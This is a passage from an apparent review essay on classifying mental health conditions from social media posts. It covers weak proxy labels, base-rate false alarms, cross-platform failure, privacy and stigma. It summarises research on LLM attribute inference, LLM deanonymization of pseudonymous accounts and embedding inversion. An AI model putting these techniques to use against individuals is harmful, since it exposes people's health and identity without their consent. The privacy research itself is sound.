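| Writing "I was diagnosed with..." | 17 | People who are joking, exaggerating or quoting someone else | Patients who keep it private, and people without a diagnosis |
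| Screening questionnaire | 14 | People having a bad fortnight, or with similar symptoms from another cause | People who don't notice or admit their symptoms |
| Diagnostic codes in medical records | 1 | People with a mistaken or outdated code | People who never sought treatment |

Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 33 accepted the first label without a further check. Most of the others added a second check, often by having people read the posts. The review found that none of the studies discussed which method suited the disorder or how many checks would be enough.

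A label based on posting in a disorder community is very broad. Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, collected the posting histories of 6,362 people found through ten everyday subreddits, such as r/AskReddit and r/Cooking. Of these, 12.4% had posted or commented at least once in one of ten mental health forums. The study counts a first post there as seeking help, regardless of who wrote it or why. The 12.4% figure is close to the share of people worldwide who have a mental health condition, about one in eight, but the people who posted are not necessarily the ones who have a condition.

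Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict which users would post in a mental health forum. Six measures of activity, including how often people posted and in how many subreddits, worked better than the words they used. The C-index, which resembles AUC but accounts for time, was 0.797 for activity and 0.763 for words. It is the chance that the model correctly predicts which of two users will post in a mental health forum sooner. The researchers acknowledge that one of the six measures, the time since a person's last post, gives the model an unfair advantage. Still, somebody who posts a lot in many places is more likely to post in any given forum, so the label partly reflects how much people use Reddit.

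Searching for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" gives a narrower label. Mankarious and colleagues did this with a set of search patterns and reported an accuracy of 96.4%. A typical mistake was matching "my brother was diagnosed". The accuracy measures how often the patterns correctly identify a person's claim to have a diagnosis, not how often the claim is true. The team still treats the labels as "gold labels" because it has no clinical information to check them against.

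Looser searches identify more people, but with more errors. Plank and Zlomuzica (2025), in *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media*, classified 9,164 Reddit users as having bipolar disorder and 6,173 as having depression, partly by searching for phrases such as "my bipolar" and "I have depression". The first phrase would match "my bipolar sister", and people also use the second to describe a bad week.

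Ma and colleagues selected people much more strictly. Their first search found 83,140 accounts, and they kept 739 people, under 1%. Some were excluded because they lacked a clear first-person statement or enough posts to study. Late in the process, the team also dropped 977 people whose statement mentioned more than one of the study's eight conditions. The remaining labels are easier to interpret, but many psychiatric patients have several disorders, so a group without such people isn't typical of patients.

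Expert judgement can remove some bad labels. For one of their three proxies, Ernala and colleagues gave two psychiatrists the posts in which 635 Twitter users said they had schizophrenia, along with the ten posts before and ten after each. The psychiatrists judged 153 of the statements (24%) genuine. They agreed closely, but neither had met the users or seen their medical histories.

### Testing the labels on patients

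Ernala and colleagues studied the proxies in the first three rows of the table above. For the affiliation label, they treated 861 Twitter followers of a support organisation, the Schizophrenia and Related Disorders Alliance of America, as people with schizophrenia. The self-report label went to 412 people who had written that they had the diagnosis, and the appraised label to the 153 whom the psychiatrists believed. They matched each group with ordinary Twitter users who had never mentioned schizophrenia and who had similar numbers of posts and followers.

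The clinical data came from 55 healthy volunteers and 88 patients aged 15 to 35 with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder. Clinicians had diagnosed the patients in structured interviews using the DSM-5 criteria. All participants provided their full Facebook or Twitter archives.

The classifiers used up to 550 measures of each person's writing. These were the 500 most frequent words and short phrases, plus 50 categories from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. The team trained one classifier on each of the three proxies and a fourth on 80% of the clinical participants. It then tested all four on the other 20%, who were 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers.

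| Training label | AUC on data like the training data | AUC on the clinical test | Patients labelled as patients | Healthy people labelled as patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

The classifier that scored best on its own data scored worst on the 29 patients and healthy volunteers. Its AUC of 0.20 is far below the 0.50 expected from guessing, and means that in 80% of the possible pairs of a patient and a volunteer, the volunteer got the higher score for schizophrenia. Labelling all 29 people as patients would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 21% to 55% for the classifiers trained on proxies and 76% for the one trained on clinical diagnoses.

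The team looked at individual mistakes to find out why. Followers of the support organisation often wrote "mental", "health" and "illness", so the affiliation classifier counted those words as signs of schizophrenia. It mislabelled a healthy volunteer whose posts included the phrase "mental screenshot of notes". It also treated swearing as a sign of not having schizophrenia, so it missed a patient who swore a lot. The appraised classifier missed another patient, who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

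Ernala and colleagues concluded that the proxy classifiers had learned to recognise people who talk openly about schizophrenia and look for support on Twitter. The patients rarely did either, and most had private accounts, which researchers cannot search for public statements about illness. The labels lacked construct validity because they measured openness about an illness instead of the illness itself. They also lacked external validity, the ability of a result to hold for people or settings outside the original data.

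This was the first study to test these proxies against patients. Its main conclusion has held up better than its exact numbers, which are unreliable. The error rate in the last column is based on only nine healthy volunteers, so each one shifts it by 11 percentage points. The proxy classifiers also had to work across websites, since they were trained on Twitter and 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook.

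The team argued that the two websites could be combined because participants' writing on them was similar. The cosine similarity between writing on the two sites, computed from word embeddings, was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers. But on a related measure, the writing of the support organisation's followers had a similarity of 0.907 to the patients' writing, which the team cites as evidence that those two groups differ. The calculations used different sets of words, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it is hard to see why 0.907 should count as evidence of a difference if 0.84 counts as similar.

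The classifier trained on clinical diagnoses was also the only one that learned from people recruited in the same way as those in the test. Facebook supplied the data for 83% of the patients but only 58% of the healthy volunteers, so differences between the websites may also have helped it tell the groups apart. The gap between 0.51 and 0.82 is therefore partly due to things other than the quality of the labels. The affiliation label is still flawed, because the classifier trained on it learned misleading words from the people in its training data.

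All four classifiers relied on word counts. A modern embedding might transfer better between websites, but a classifier using it would still learn to recognise the people who had been labelled.

### How later studies have responded

Research since 2019 has gone in different directions. Mankarious and colleagues' F1 scores, for example, still measure agreement with self-reports instead of with diagnoses.

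Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by claiming to measure only "language-visible burden", the difficulty that a reader can see in someone's posts. For each condition, they listed four or five kinds of difficulty, with words and phrases for each, and calculated what share of these kinds appeared in a post. They then compared periods before and after the person first wrote about having the diagnosis.

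In the periods before people said they had a condition, the highest average score was only 0.9% for ADHD and 4.9% for bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. Most posts by people who say they have one of these conditions contain none of the words on its list, partly because the lists miss many difficulties. In a test sample, they found only 37% of those that human readers marked. Individuals' scores also showed no clear rise as the statement approached. Somebody reading a few posts from one of these people would usually have seen little sign of the condition.

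Plank and Zlomuzica's results are more encouraging, at least for groups. The users they studied wrote more about hospital stays, substance abuse and disturbed mood around the time of a bipolar diagnosis, and in later years their discussion of mood symptoms rose and fell in a 12-month cycle. Clinicians know that bipolar symptoms can vary with the seasons, and a group made up mostly of relatives and people pretending to be ill probably wouldn't show such a pattern. But the program used to date the diagnoses was right in 75% of cases, so the timeline for any one user could easily be wrong.

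### Studies that know who is ill

Several studies have linked people's writing to a clinical assessment or a medical record, and they are the best evidence that language carries information about one person's health. In an early example, the review's only study based on diagnostic codes, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) compared the Facebook posts of 683 emergency department patients with their medical records. Of these patients, 114 had a recorded diagnosis of depression. The model used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis and had an AUC of 0.69. That is far above guessing and roughly as good as a screening questionnaire, but well below the 0.80 to 0.95 that classifiers trained on proxies scored on their own data in 2019.

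Another approach is to compare people with themselves. In *Data Infrastructures in Context*, De Choudhury describes a study of 110 young people in the early stages of psychosis who shared their Facebook archives, 51 of whom relapsed and went to hospital during the study period. The model was trained only on periods when patients were relatively well, then used to detect departures from that pattern. This makes sense when relapses are rare and the illness looks different in each patient.

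The model flagged 39 of the 49 months that came before a hospital stay, but also 45 of the 72 healthy periods. Medical records existed for 20 of those 45 periods, and 18 of the 20 mentioned psychotic symptoms, so many of the "healthy" periods may not have been healthy. It would help to know how often records also mentioned symptoms in the 27 healthy periods that were not flagged, because if it was nearly as often, a flag would be weak evidence of symptoms.

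Recent work has moved from public posts to what teenagers type on their phones. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), Isaac Treves and colleagues report that large language models can predict a depressed mood within days from teenagers' smartphone data. They are developing an app that would respond by encouraging more positive patterns of thought. Predicting a coming mood is a narrower claim than a diagnosis and easier to check.

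In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of teenagers at raised risk of suicide, with 208 and 257 members. According to the study's preprint, the groups typed more than six million entries, including messages and web searches. The researchers built a list of words and phrases that young people use about suicide and tested it on 171,468 labelled entries. The list identified suicide-related text better than lists made for other age groups, and better than language models that had seen only a few examples. The test measured whether an entry was about suicide, which doesn't show that the writer was suicidal, because a teenager may type such words about a song or a friend.

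Some studies use speech or writing that people produce for the study. In *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, a language model rated the depression of 108 people who had each had a clinical interview, using their short daily video diaries. The correlation between the model's ratings and a person's own ratings over time was 0.45, so the model's ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the person's own. Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, asked people to write about the past two weeks and fill in a depression questionnaire. The tone of the writing predicted how their scores would change three weeks later, after allowing for their current symptoms and mood. AI ratings of the tone were as useful as human ratings.

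The people in these studies knew that researchers would analyse their words, and the researchers knew something about their health from another source. Neither is true when a classifier is trained on posts from r/depression. The positive results make it plausible that some of what the classifier learns is related to depression, but not that its label for a particular user is right.

### Why a group pattern doesn't describe each member

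Mankarious and colleagues' data show that even a large difference between groups can be a poor guide to individuals. The researchers compared the word use of people who reported a diagnosis with that of the control group using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

People who reported depression used more emotion words than controls, with d = 0.76, which psychologists would call a fairly large effect. But if both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the depression group would use more emotion words than a random control only about 70% of the time. A cutoff low enough to catch 80% of the depression group would also catch 53% of the controls. For words about sadness, d was just 0.10, so the person who reported depression would use more of them about 53% of the time,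 close to the 50% expected by chance.

Classifiers combine many such differences, so they do better than any single measure. The same arithmetic applies to the combined score, because an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.75.

Pooling text makes the problem worse, because an average can hide what individuals wrote. Suppose 2% of the words in a forum with 100 equally active members are angry. All 100 members might use 2% angry words, or 20 might use 10% and the other 80 none. Drawing conclusions about members from a group average is called an ecological fallacy. In the hate-speech study, half of the batches of posts had a Cluster B label, but this is not an estimate of how many members would get that label, let alone how many have a disorder.

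### Why most people a classifier flags may not be ill

Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 users of a website, 2% of whom have a certain disorder. It flags 80% of the users who have the disorder (its recall, or sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Have the disorder | Don't have it | Total |
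|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags them | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Classifier clears them | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people the classifier flags, 160 (14%) have the disorder. This percentage is the classifier's precision, which doctors call its positive predictive value. The other 980 are false alarms, even though the classifier is right about 80% of the people who are ill and 90% of those who aren't. False alarms outnumber correct flags because 9,800 people don't have the disorder and only 200 do.

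With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of people who have the disorder, the formula is:

positive predictive value = s × p ÷ [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

The positive predictive value depends heavily on p, the share of people who have the disorder, which researchers often set themselves when they put together a dataset. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 67% if 20% of people had the disorder, and 89% if half did. In Utsa's anxiety data, for example, half the posts came from anxiety communities. Precision measured on such data is a poor guide to how the classifier would do on a whole website. To reach a positive predictive value of even 50% in the example, the classifier would have to correctly identify 98.4% of the healthy users as healthy, instead of 90%.

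In a 2026 study, researchers interviewed children about stressful events early in their lives. Features of the children's answers predicted symptoms and diagnoses up to six years later, according to NIH's *A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026). The supplement to the study, *Natural language processing of youth speech predicts psychopathology across adolescence* (2026), reports a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 72.4% for 204 young people, 20.1% of whom had a disorder. The model flagged 73 of them, and 28 of those 73 (38%) had a disorder. If only 2% had a disorder, as in the example above, fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct.

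The same problem affects the study of relapses. Its test included every month before a hospital stay but only a tenth of the 719 healthy periods. If the model had flagged healthy periods at the same rate across all 719, it would have raised about 450 false alarms along with the 39 correct ones, so about 8% of its alarms would have come before a hospital stay.

Such a classifier could still be useful if the next step takes little effort and is harmless, such as showing someone a link to a questionnaire. In the main example, 14% of the people it flags have the disorder, compared with 2% of everyone tested, and only 40 of the 8,860 people it doesn't flag have it. But a flag is a poor basis for treating someone as ill.

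They are also optimistic for a classifier trained on a community, because they depend on sensitivity and specificity measured on people whose health is known. Shewcraft's recall of 0.63 for r/ptsd, for example, is a share of posts, not of patients.

### Do the classifiers work elsewhere?

A classifier's error rates can also change when it is used on a new website. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* notes that the same person writes differently in different places. One team it cites compared WhatsApp, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram and found clear differences in how people expressed themselves. Another found that text messages were more useful than tweets for detecting depression, perhaps because people are franker in private.

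In 2020, Keith Harrigian and colleagues trained models to detect depression using data from one social media platform, and the models were much less accurate on data from other platforms. This fits with Jin and colleagues' comparison of Weibo and Twitter, in which people's word use depended more on the website than on the disorder. Similarly, Ma and colleagues cite research in which the same Reddit users wrote differently in anxiety forums and in neutral ones. But members of anxiety forums still differed from other people when both wrote in neutral forums, so the forum does not explain all of the difference.

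For some tasks, time may matter less than a change of place. Ahmed and colleagues held back their most recent four years of data, and their best model had a C-index of 0.856 on it, slightly higher than the 0.823 in cross-validation. However, the model was predicting who would post in a mental health forum, and people's Reddit habits may be more stable than slang or the way they describe an illness.

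There is much less evidence for languages other than English. In Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 54 of the 75 studies used English and 14 used Chinese. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a study of 445 patients aged 10 to 18 at three Turkish clinics, also notes that most of the evidence comes from English-speaking adults. The patients completed 24 unfinished sentences and two questionnaires, and those who used more words for negative emotions tended to report worse symptoms. This suggests that a basic link between language and mood isn't limited to English. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on English posts would work in Turkish, because the researchers used a Turkish word list made for the purpose.

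Differences between groups of people are a problem for other kinds of data too. NIMH's *Smartphone data may not reliably predict depression risk in diverse groups* describes a study in which Daniel Adler of Cornell University and colleagues used records of behaviour from 650 people's phones, rather than text, to predict depression risk. Smaller studies of more similar people had looked promising, but the models performed poorly on this larger and more varied group, even though most of its members were white women on middle or high incomes.

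The most direct evidence on race and language is a 2024 study by Sunny Rai and colleagues of Facebook posts by Black and white Americans who had filled in a depression questionnaire. White people with more severe depression used "I" more often, but there was no such link among Black people. Models that predicted the severity of depression worked fairly well for white people and poorly for Black people, even when trained only on Black people's posts. Adding more Black users to the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a classifier's published error rate may combine quite different rates for Black and white users. Reddit doesn't record its users' race, so a study that takes its labels from subreddits can't check for this difference.

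## What does this kind of inference do to privacy?

People can run a classifier on individuals even when its error rate is high. Someone who has trained a model on posts from r/depression or r/bpd can give it text from anywhere, such as comments about recipes, football or work. It returns a label or score for each writer, whether or not that person has ever mentioned their health. The writers usually have no way of finding out that they were classified.

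Ordinary posts carry some information about mental health. Jin and colleagues' classifiers could often identify members of disorder communities from what they wrote on their own Weibo pages. Ahmed and colleagues predicted who would post in a mental health forum using only what people had written elsewhere beforehand. Among users they found through everyday subreddits who later posted in such a forum, the median time from first recorded post to that forum post was 577 days. The model doesn't detect illness, but it can single out people who have not yet posted in a mental health forum.

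### Disclosure, inference and re-identification

Disclosure means revealing a fact about oneself. Inference means working out or guessing a fact about someone else from what they wrote for other reasons. Re-identification means connecting an unnamed account or record to a real person.

Suppose a woman writes on Reddit under a made-up name. If she says in r/bipolarreddit that she takes lithium, she discloses health information to readers who don't know who she is. If she writes only about cooking, and a program finds that her comments resemble posts in r/bipolarreddit, somebody has made an inference about her health without her disclosing anything. If a reader works out her name from the town and employer she has mentioned, the reader has re-identified her.

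A person posting online can limit what she discloses by choosing her words, her forum and her username. She has much less control over what a program infers, because she can't tell which details of her writing it will use. If someone then identifies her, they can link everything on the account, including any inferred diagnosis, to her name.

### What language models infer from ordinary posts

Inferring personal details from text used to take a skilled reader or a specially trained program. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that general-purpose language models could do it cheaply. They took 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer the writers' age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time, ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for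 income. One of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

The researchers created the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, so the 85.5% score measures GPT-4's agreement with careful human readers. They tested only the 1,066 answers they were reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight attributes, and they chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal information. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could infer most of a typical user's details. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models can probably infer more.

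None of the eight attributes was about health, but the study shows that leaving out the obvious words gives people little protection. When the team used a commercial tool to remove place names and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still far better than guessing. Similarly, Boulila and colleagues' classifiers could still sort many posts with the names of conditions hidden.

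In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) tested a much simpler system, closer to the classifiers that researchers train on disorder communities. They used a small model to embed more than a million Reddit comments, then trained basic classifiers to predict the writer's sex, age group, country and personality type. The labels came from what users had said about themselves. Compared with always guessing the more common group, average macro-F1 was 0.25 higher for sex and 0.20 to 0.23 higher for the personality traits.

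These gains are smaller than they look. If the two groups are the same size, always choosing one of them gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 brings it to only 0.58, a little above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. The researchers also focused on the combinations of forum and trait that had looked promising in earlier runs. A program this basic can infer little from a single comment, though a person's whole history would give it much more data.

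The closest test involving mental health used conversations instead of posts. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, drew 240 profiles from a US health survey. They had Anthropic's Claude play each person in a chat with a supportive chatbot and told it to treat personal information as private by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes. It got 33% of the average profile right with its first guesses and 41% when any of three guesses counted. Its first guess about the person's past or present mental health conditions was correct in 222 of the 240 conversations.

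That last result probably overstates the risk to real people. In real counselling transcripts, the same kind of analysis found evidence about mental health conditions in 58% of conversations, compared with 98% of the simulated ones. A model playing a distressed person seems to talk about symptoms more readily than real people do. The simulated users revealed much less about their sex, age and education than real clients did, so the study may understate the exposure of those details. The study also doesn't cleanly separate disclosure from inference, because an attribute counted as disclosed whenever GPT-5.4 found evidence for it.

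Research on this risk is still sparse. *Position* (2025), a review of work on privacy and language models, found that 5.8% of published studies addressed indirect inference of personal attributes. Most researchers have studied other problems, such as models repeating private text from their training data.

### Linking a pseudonymous account to a person

Many people write in disorder communities because nobody there knows their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well online anonymity holds up against current language models. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After the team removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an AI system with web access correctly identified 226 of the users, named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in nearly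 all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The team also tested how well language models could match two sets of writing by the same people. This table shows the share of people the system matched correctly when it was set so that 99% of the matches it made were right.

| Writing to match | Number of candidates | People matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45% |
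| Posts in r/movies and in five smaller film forums | 9,781 | 3% |
| Reddit comments from two periods a year apart | 10,000 | About a third |

An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers or film ratings, matched almost nobody at that level of caution.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to identify than most, since they weren't trying to hide. The right person was also always among the candidates in the tests in the table. In practice, many accounts would have no match in the data, so the system would make more false matches.

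The film results are a better guide to what happens when people stick to one subject, and they show that people who write more are easier to match. When the team accepted matches that were 90% reliable, it identified 3% of people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single post from a new account is probably hard to link to anyone, but someone who has spent years in r/bpd describing a job, a marriage and a hospital stay has revealed much more identifying detail.

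Removing names from documents doesn't guarantee privacy either. Anthropic published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists, and Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of those who discussed their past research. They judged nine of the system's identifications correct and two doubtful, though they couldn't fully verify any of them.

### Why deleting a post may not remove it

People can delete what they've written on Reddit, but much of the research on disorder communities uses archives that hold separate copies of the site. If the writer deletes a post after it has been archived, the copy doesn't change, and anyone who has downloaded the archive still has the text.

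In August 2024, Plank and Zlomuzica downloaded all the available Reddit data from 2005 to 2023 from the Pushshift project, then extracted the complete posting histories of 60,454 people, a total of 265.9 million posts. They also inferred each person's age and gender from word use, a routine step in such research. Staab and colleagues used comments from Pushshift that were written between 2012 and early 2016, so they were at least seven years old when the team tested the models. Archives preserve posts even from forums that no longer exist, which is how Alexander and Wang could study r/Incels years after Reddit had banned it.

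Researchers commonly drop posts that an archive marks as deleted or removed. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) began with 815,506 archived posts from *r/ADHD* and had 459,095 left after this step. The other 44% includes posts that moderators removed as well as posts that their writers deleted. This step respects the deletions that the archive recorded, but it can't remove posts that writers deleted after the archive made its final copy.

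Being able to delete posts may matter especially to some of the people these classifiers try to find. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which people with more traits of borderline personality disorder reported posting, regretting or deleting posts more often than others did. An archive can keep posts after their writers delete them. A label inferred from a post is even harder to remove, because the writer is unlikely to know that it exists.

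### Recovering text from embeddings

Deleting the posts and keeping only their embeddings doesn't necessarily protect the writers. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers that nobody can read directly, but a program can learn to turn embeddings back into text, a process called embedding inversion.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed texts from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the model that Alexander and Wang used for hate speech, they recovered 60.9% of texts exactly when the texts were about 32 tokens (roughly 24 words) long, and 8% when they were about 81 tokens long. With a different embedding model, they reconstructed short extracts from hospital notes, into which other researchers had inserted fake names. They recovered 89% of the full names, but only 26% of the extracts word for word.

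More recent commercial models have the same weakness. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a post's title, from their embeddings. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one of the models in Shewcraft's comparison, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the ends. The health questions may have been easier because many follow a pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of something. They were written for a chatbot, so the result may not apply to personal accounts of illness.

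According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), some later attacks need only a few leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, or a substitute for the original model.

The pooled embeddings in the hate-speech study are probably safer than embeddings of single posts, because each represents up to about 8,000 tokens and exact recovery of the text already drops sharply between 32 and 81 tokens. Neither team tested anything that long. Researchers who publish embeddings of single posts, especially short ones, may be publishing some of the text. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings may help. In Morris and colleagues' test, it reduced one measure of reconstruction to 13% of its original value, while the embeddings remained almost as useful for searching. They describe this as a defence against simple attacks.

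### Why researchers often don't ask for consent

In the United States, the usual rules on human subjects research apply when researchers interact with people or obtain private information that identifies them. Many teams argue that reading public posts does neither. In *Using Large Language Models to Understand Suicidality*, which used archived posts from 16 mental health subreddits, the researchers noted that Reddit informs users in its terms that their posts are public. The University of Georgia's Human Subjects Office classified the project as "Not Human Research". In *Privacy Discourse and Emotional Dynamics in Mental Health Information Interaction on Reddit* (2025), the team classified its own work the same way because it had no contact with the writers. For a similar reason, Ahmed and colleagues didn't seek ethical approval to collect the histories of more than 12,000 people, some 8.6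 million posts and comments.

This argument works better for reading posts than for making inferences from them. A comment about cooking is public, but a prediction that its writer will seek help for a mental health problem is new information that the writer never published. The argument also assumes that usernames don't identify anyone, and Lermen and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) lists the gap between ethics committees and social media research as one of three main areas of concern.

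Some teams take more care than the rules seem to require. Plank and Zlomuzica obtained approval from their university's ethics committee and published no usernames. They also quoted no posts, because a search engine can trace an exact quotation to its author. In *Understanding How Discourse Themes in an Online Mental Health Community on Twitter/X*, a researcher wrote to the organisers of #bipolarclub, a community for people with bipolar disorder, and won their support before starting the study. Asking them first gave the community a chance to object, though the organisers' support isn't the same as each member's consent.

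### What users and patients think

People's views of this kind of inference depend heavily on who wants the information, why, and whether anyone asks them first. Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, surveyed 183 UK social media users about software that would look for signs of depression in Facebook posts so that charities could target advertisements for their services. Of those who answered each question, 60% supported the idea and 44% would agree to it for their own posts. Only 15% would be comfortable if it happened without their explicit consent.

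The participants in Ford and colleagues' study worried mainly about privacy, intrusion and being "outed" as having depression. They were slightly less uncomfortable with a computer reading their posts than with a person doing it. Only 23% thought that a recent low mood would be evident from their public activity. The study recruited partly through mental health charities, and 62% of the participants had experienced symptoms serious enough to consider seeking help. The percentages therefore don't represent all British users, but the sample does include many of the people that such software would look for.

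Participants in smaller and more specialised studies set similar conditions. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, a review of the field, describes a 2016 focus-group study of 26 Twitter users, who broadly accepted the use of public tweets to monitor the health of a population as long as nobody could see who had written them. In *#BeSeen*, a British study of young people and self-harm images, most participants were positive about researchers using their posts but wanted to be asked for consent first.

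Young people surveyed for *Exploring the Views of Young People* considered their social media data more personal than their health data and were less willing to share it for mental health research. This counts against the view that public posts need less protection because anyone can read them.

Patients can be willing to share posts with someone they know. Rieger, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatry Outpatients’ Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data*, surveyed 238 people in an American clinic's waiting room. Of the 133 who had a social media account and were in talk therapy, 99 said they would show their posts to their therapist. A therapist can ask what a post meant, and the patient can stop sharing, but neither is possible when a stranger runs a classifier on an archive.

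### Where organisations have used such tools

The Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Samaritans Radar in October 2014. It scanned tweets for phrases that might signal distress and emailed alerts to followers who had signed up, without telling the people whose tweets it scanned. The tweets were public, but critics objected that bullies and stalkers could use the alerts to learn when someone was vulnerable. The charity suspended the app after nine days and later closed it permanently.

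Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. It had developed the software using posts that users had reported. Staff check what the software finds and can contact emergency services. When Facebook extended the system to other countries, it left out the European Union.

Both systems looked for signs of immediate danger and didn't sort people by psychiatric disorder. Facebook's goes further than Radar in that it can lead to the police visiting someone's home. But it has a clearer purpose, and trained staff check the results before anyone acts on them.

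The researchers who built classifiers from disorder communities report no use of them by employers, insurers, police or border agencies in 2025 or 2026. This isn't strong evidence that nobody has tried, since an organisation screening people this way would have little reason to announce it. Staab and colleagues warn that inferred information could serve political campaigns, profiling or stalking, and Chancellor and colleagues warn of "bad or unaccountable actors", but both are describing possible misuse rather than reported cases.

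### Why a wrong guess is also a privacy harm

A false label can violate someone's privacy even though it reveals no true fact about them. An employer who sees "bipolar disorder" beside an applicant's name may act on it whether or not it is true, and the applicant may never learn why they didn't get the job. If they do find out, the obvious way to correct the error is to show the employer their medical history, which means giving up real private information.

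When a disorder is rare, most people labelled with it from their text would not have it. The Twitter users in the 2016 study said that a wrong label of depression would be stigmatising if it were linked to their identity.

### Monitoring groups without naming anyone

Supporters of this research can argue that much of its value doesn't depend on labelling individuals. Low and colleagues followed how support communities changed in early 2020 without deciding whether any member was ill. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using their predictions to direct peer support towards communities at higher risk "rather than individuals". A health service could use similar estimates to decide where to offer help, and false alarms about particular people would do less damage because nobody would receive a label.

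This is a good reply, and it fits what the Twitter users in the 2016 study were willing to accept, but its strength depends on what data the researchers keep. They can publish a single figure for a whole forum and still have a file of usernames, posts and individual scores that others could steal or reuse. Ahmed and colleagues' model, for example, calculates a risk for each user, so directing help to communities instead is a choice about how to use the results. Teams that need only group figures can make that choice harder to reverse by deleting the usernames and individual scores after calculating the totals.

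## How can these labels harm people who have a diagnosis?

Deleting usernames and individual scores protects the people who wrote the posts, but it does little for other people with the disorder named in the label. If researchers report that hateful forums resemble forums for borderline or narcissistic personality disorder, the claim can change how others see anyone with those diagnoses, including people who have never used Reddit. The likely harm depends on how others already treat people with these diagnoses, and the best evidence on that treatment is about borderline personality disorder.

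### What people with borderline personality disorder report

In *Borderline personality disorder and stigma*, researchers asked 33 people with the diagnosis and 30 carers which words had hurt them and which had helped. All 63 had encountered stigmatising language. People with the diagnosis often felt inadequate or frustrated when others trivialised their needs or didn't see them as individuals, and carers were often frustrated when others blamed them. Both groups valued language that showed acceptance. People who volunteer for a study of stigma are probably more likely than others to have experienced it, so the study is better evidence of what stigma is like than of how common it is.

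*Is the Prejudice Towards People With Borderline Personality Disorder Model Reflective of Lived Experience?* (2026) describes interviews with 13 Australians who have the disorder. The researchers used the interviews to check a questionnaire that divides prejudice into four attitudes: fear and avoidance, malevolence, authoritarianism and unpredictability. All 13 people had experienced all four. A headline linking the disorder to hate speech would closely match the first two.

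The diagnosis can also affect medical care. Seal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in the Australian state of Victoria who had experience of it, along with staff from emergency departments and psychiatric wards. Participants said their care got worse once staff learned of the diagnosis, whether from their notes, a shift handover or the patients themselves. In one account, a nurse manager used an obscene insult about a patient in a room full of staff, and no one objected. Other participants remembered kind staff in emergency departments.

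*Uncomfortable narratives of borderline personality disorder*, a National Elf Service review, describes clear limits to the study. The team interviewed 21 clinicians but used only nine of the interviews, because clinicians in specialist services gave very different accounts. The results therefore apply to emergency and ward care. The reviewer, who openly opposes the diagnosis, also notes that the study doesn't prove that staff attitudes made care worse.

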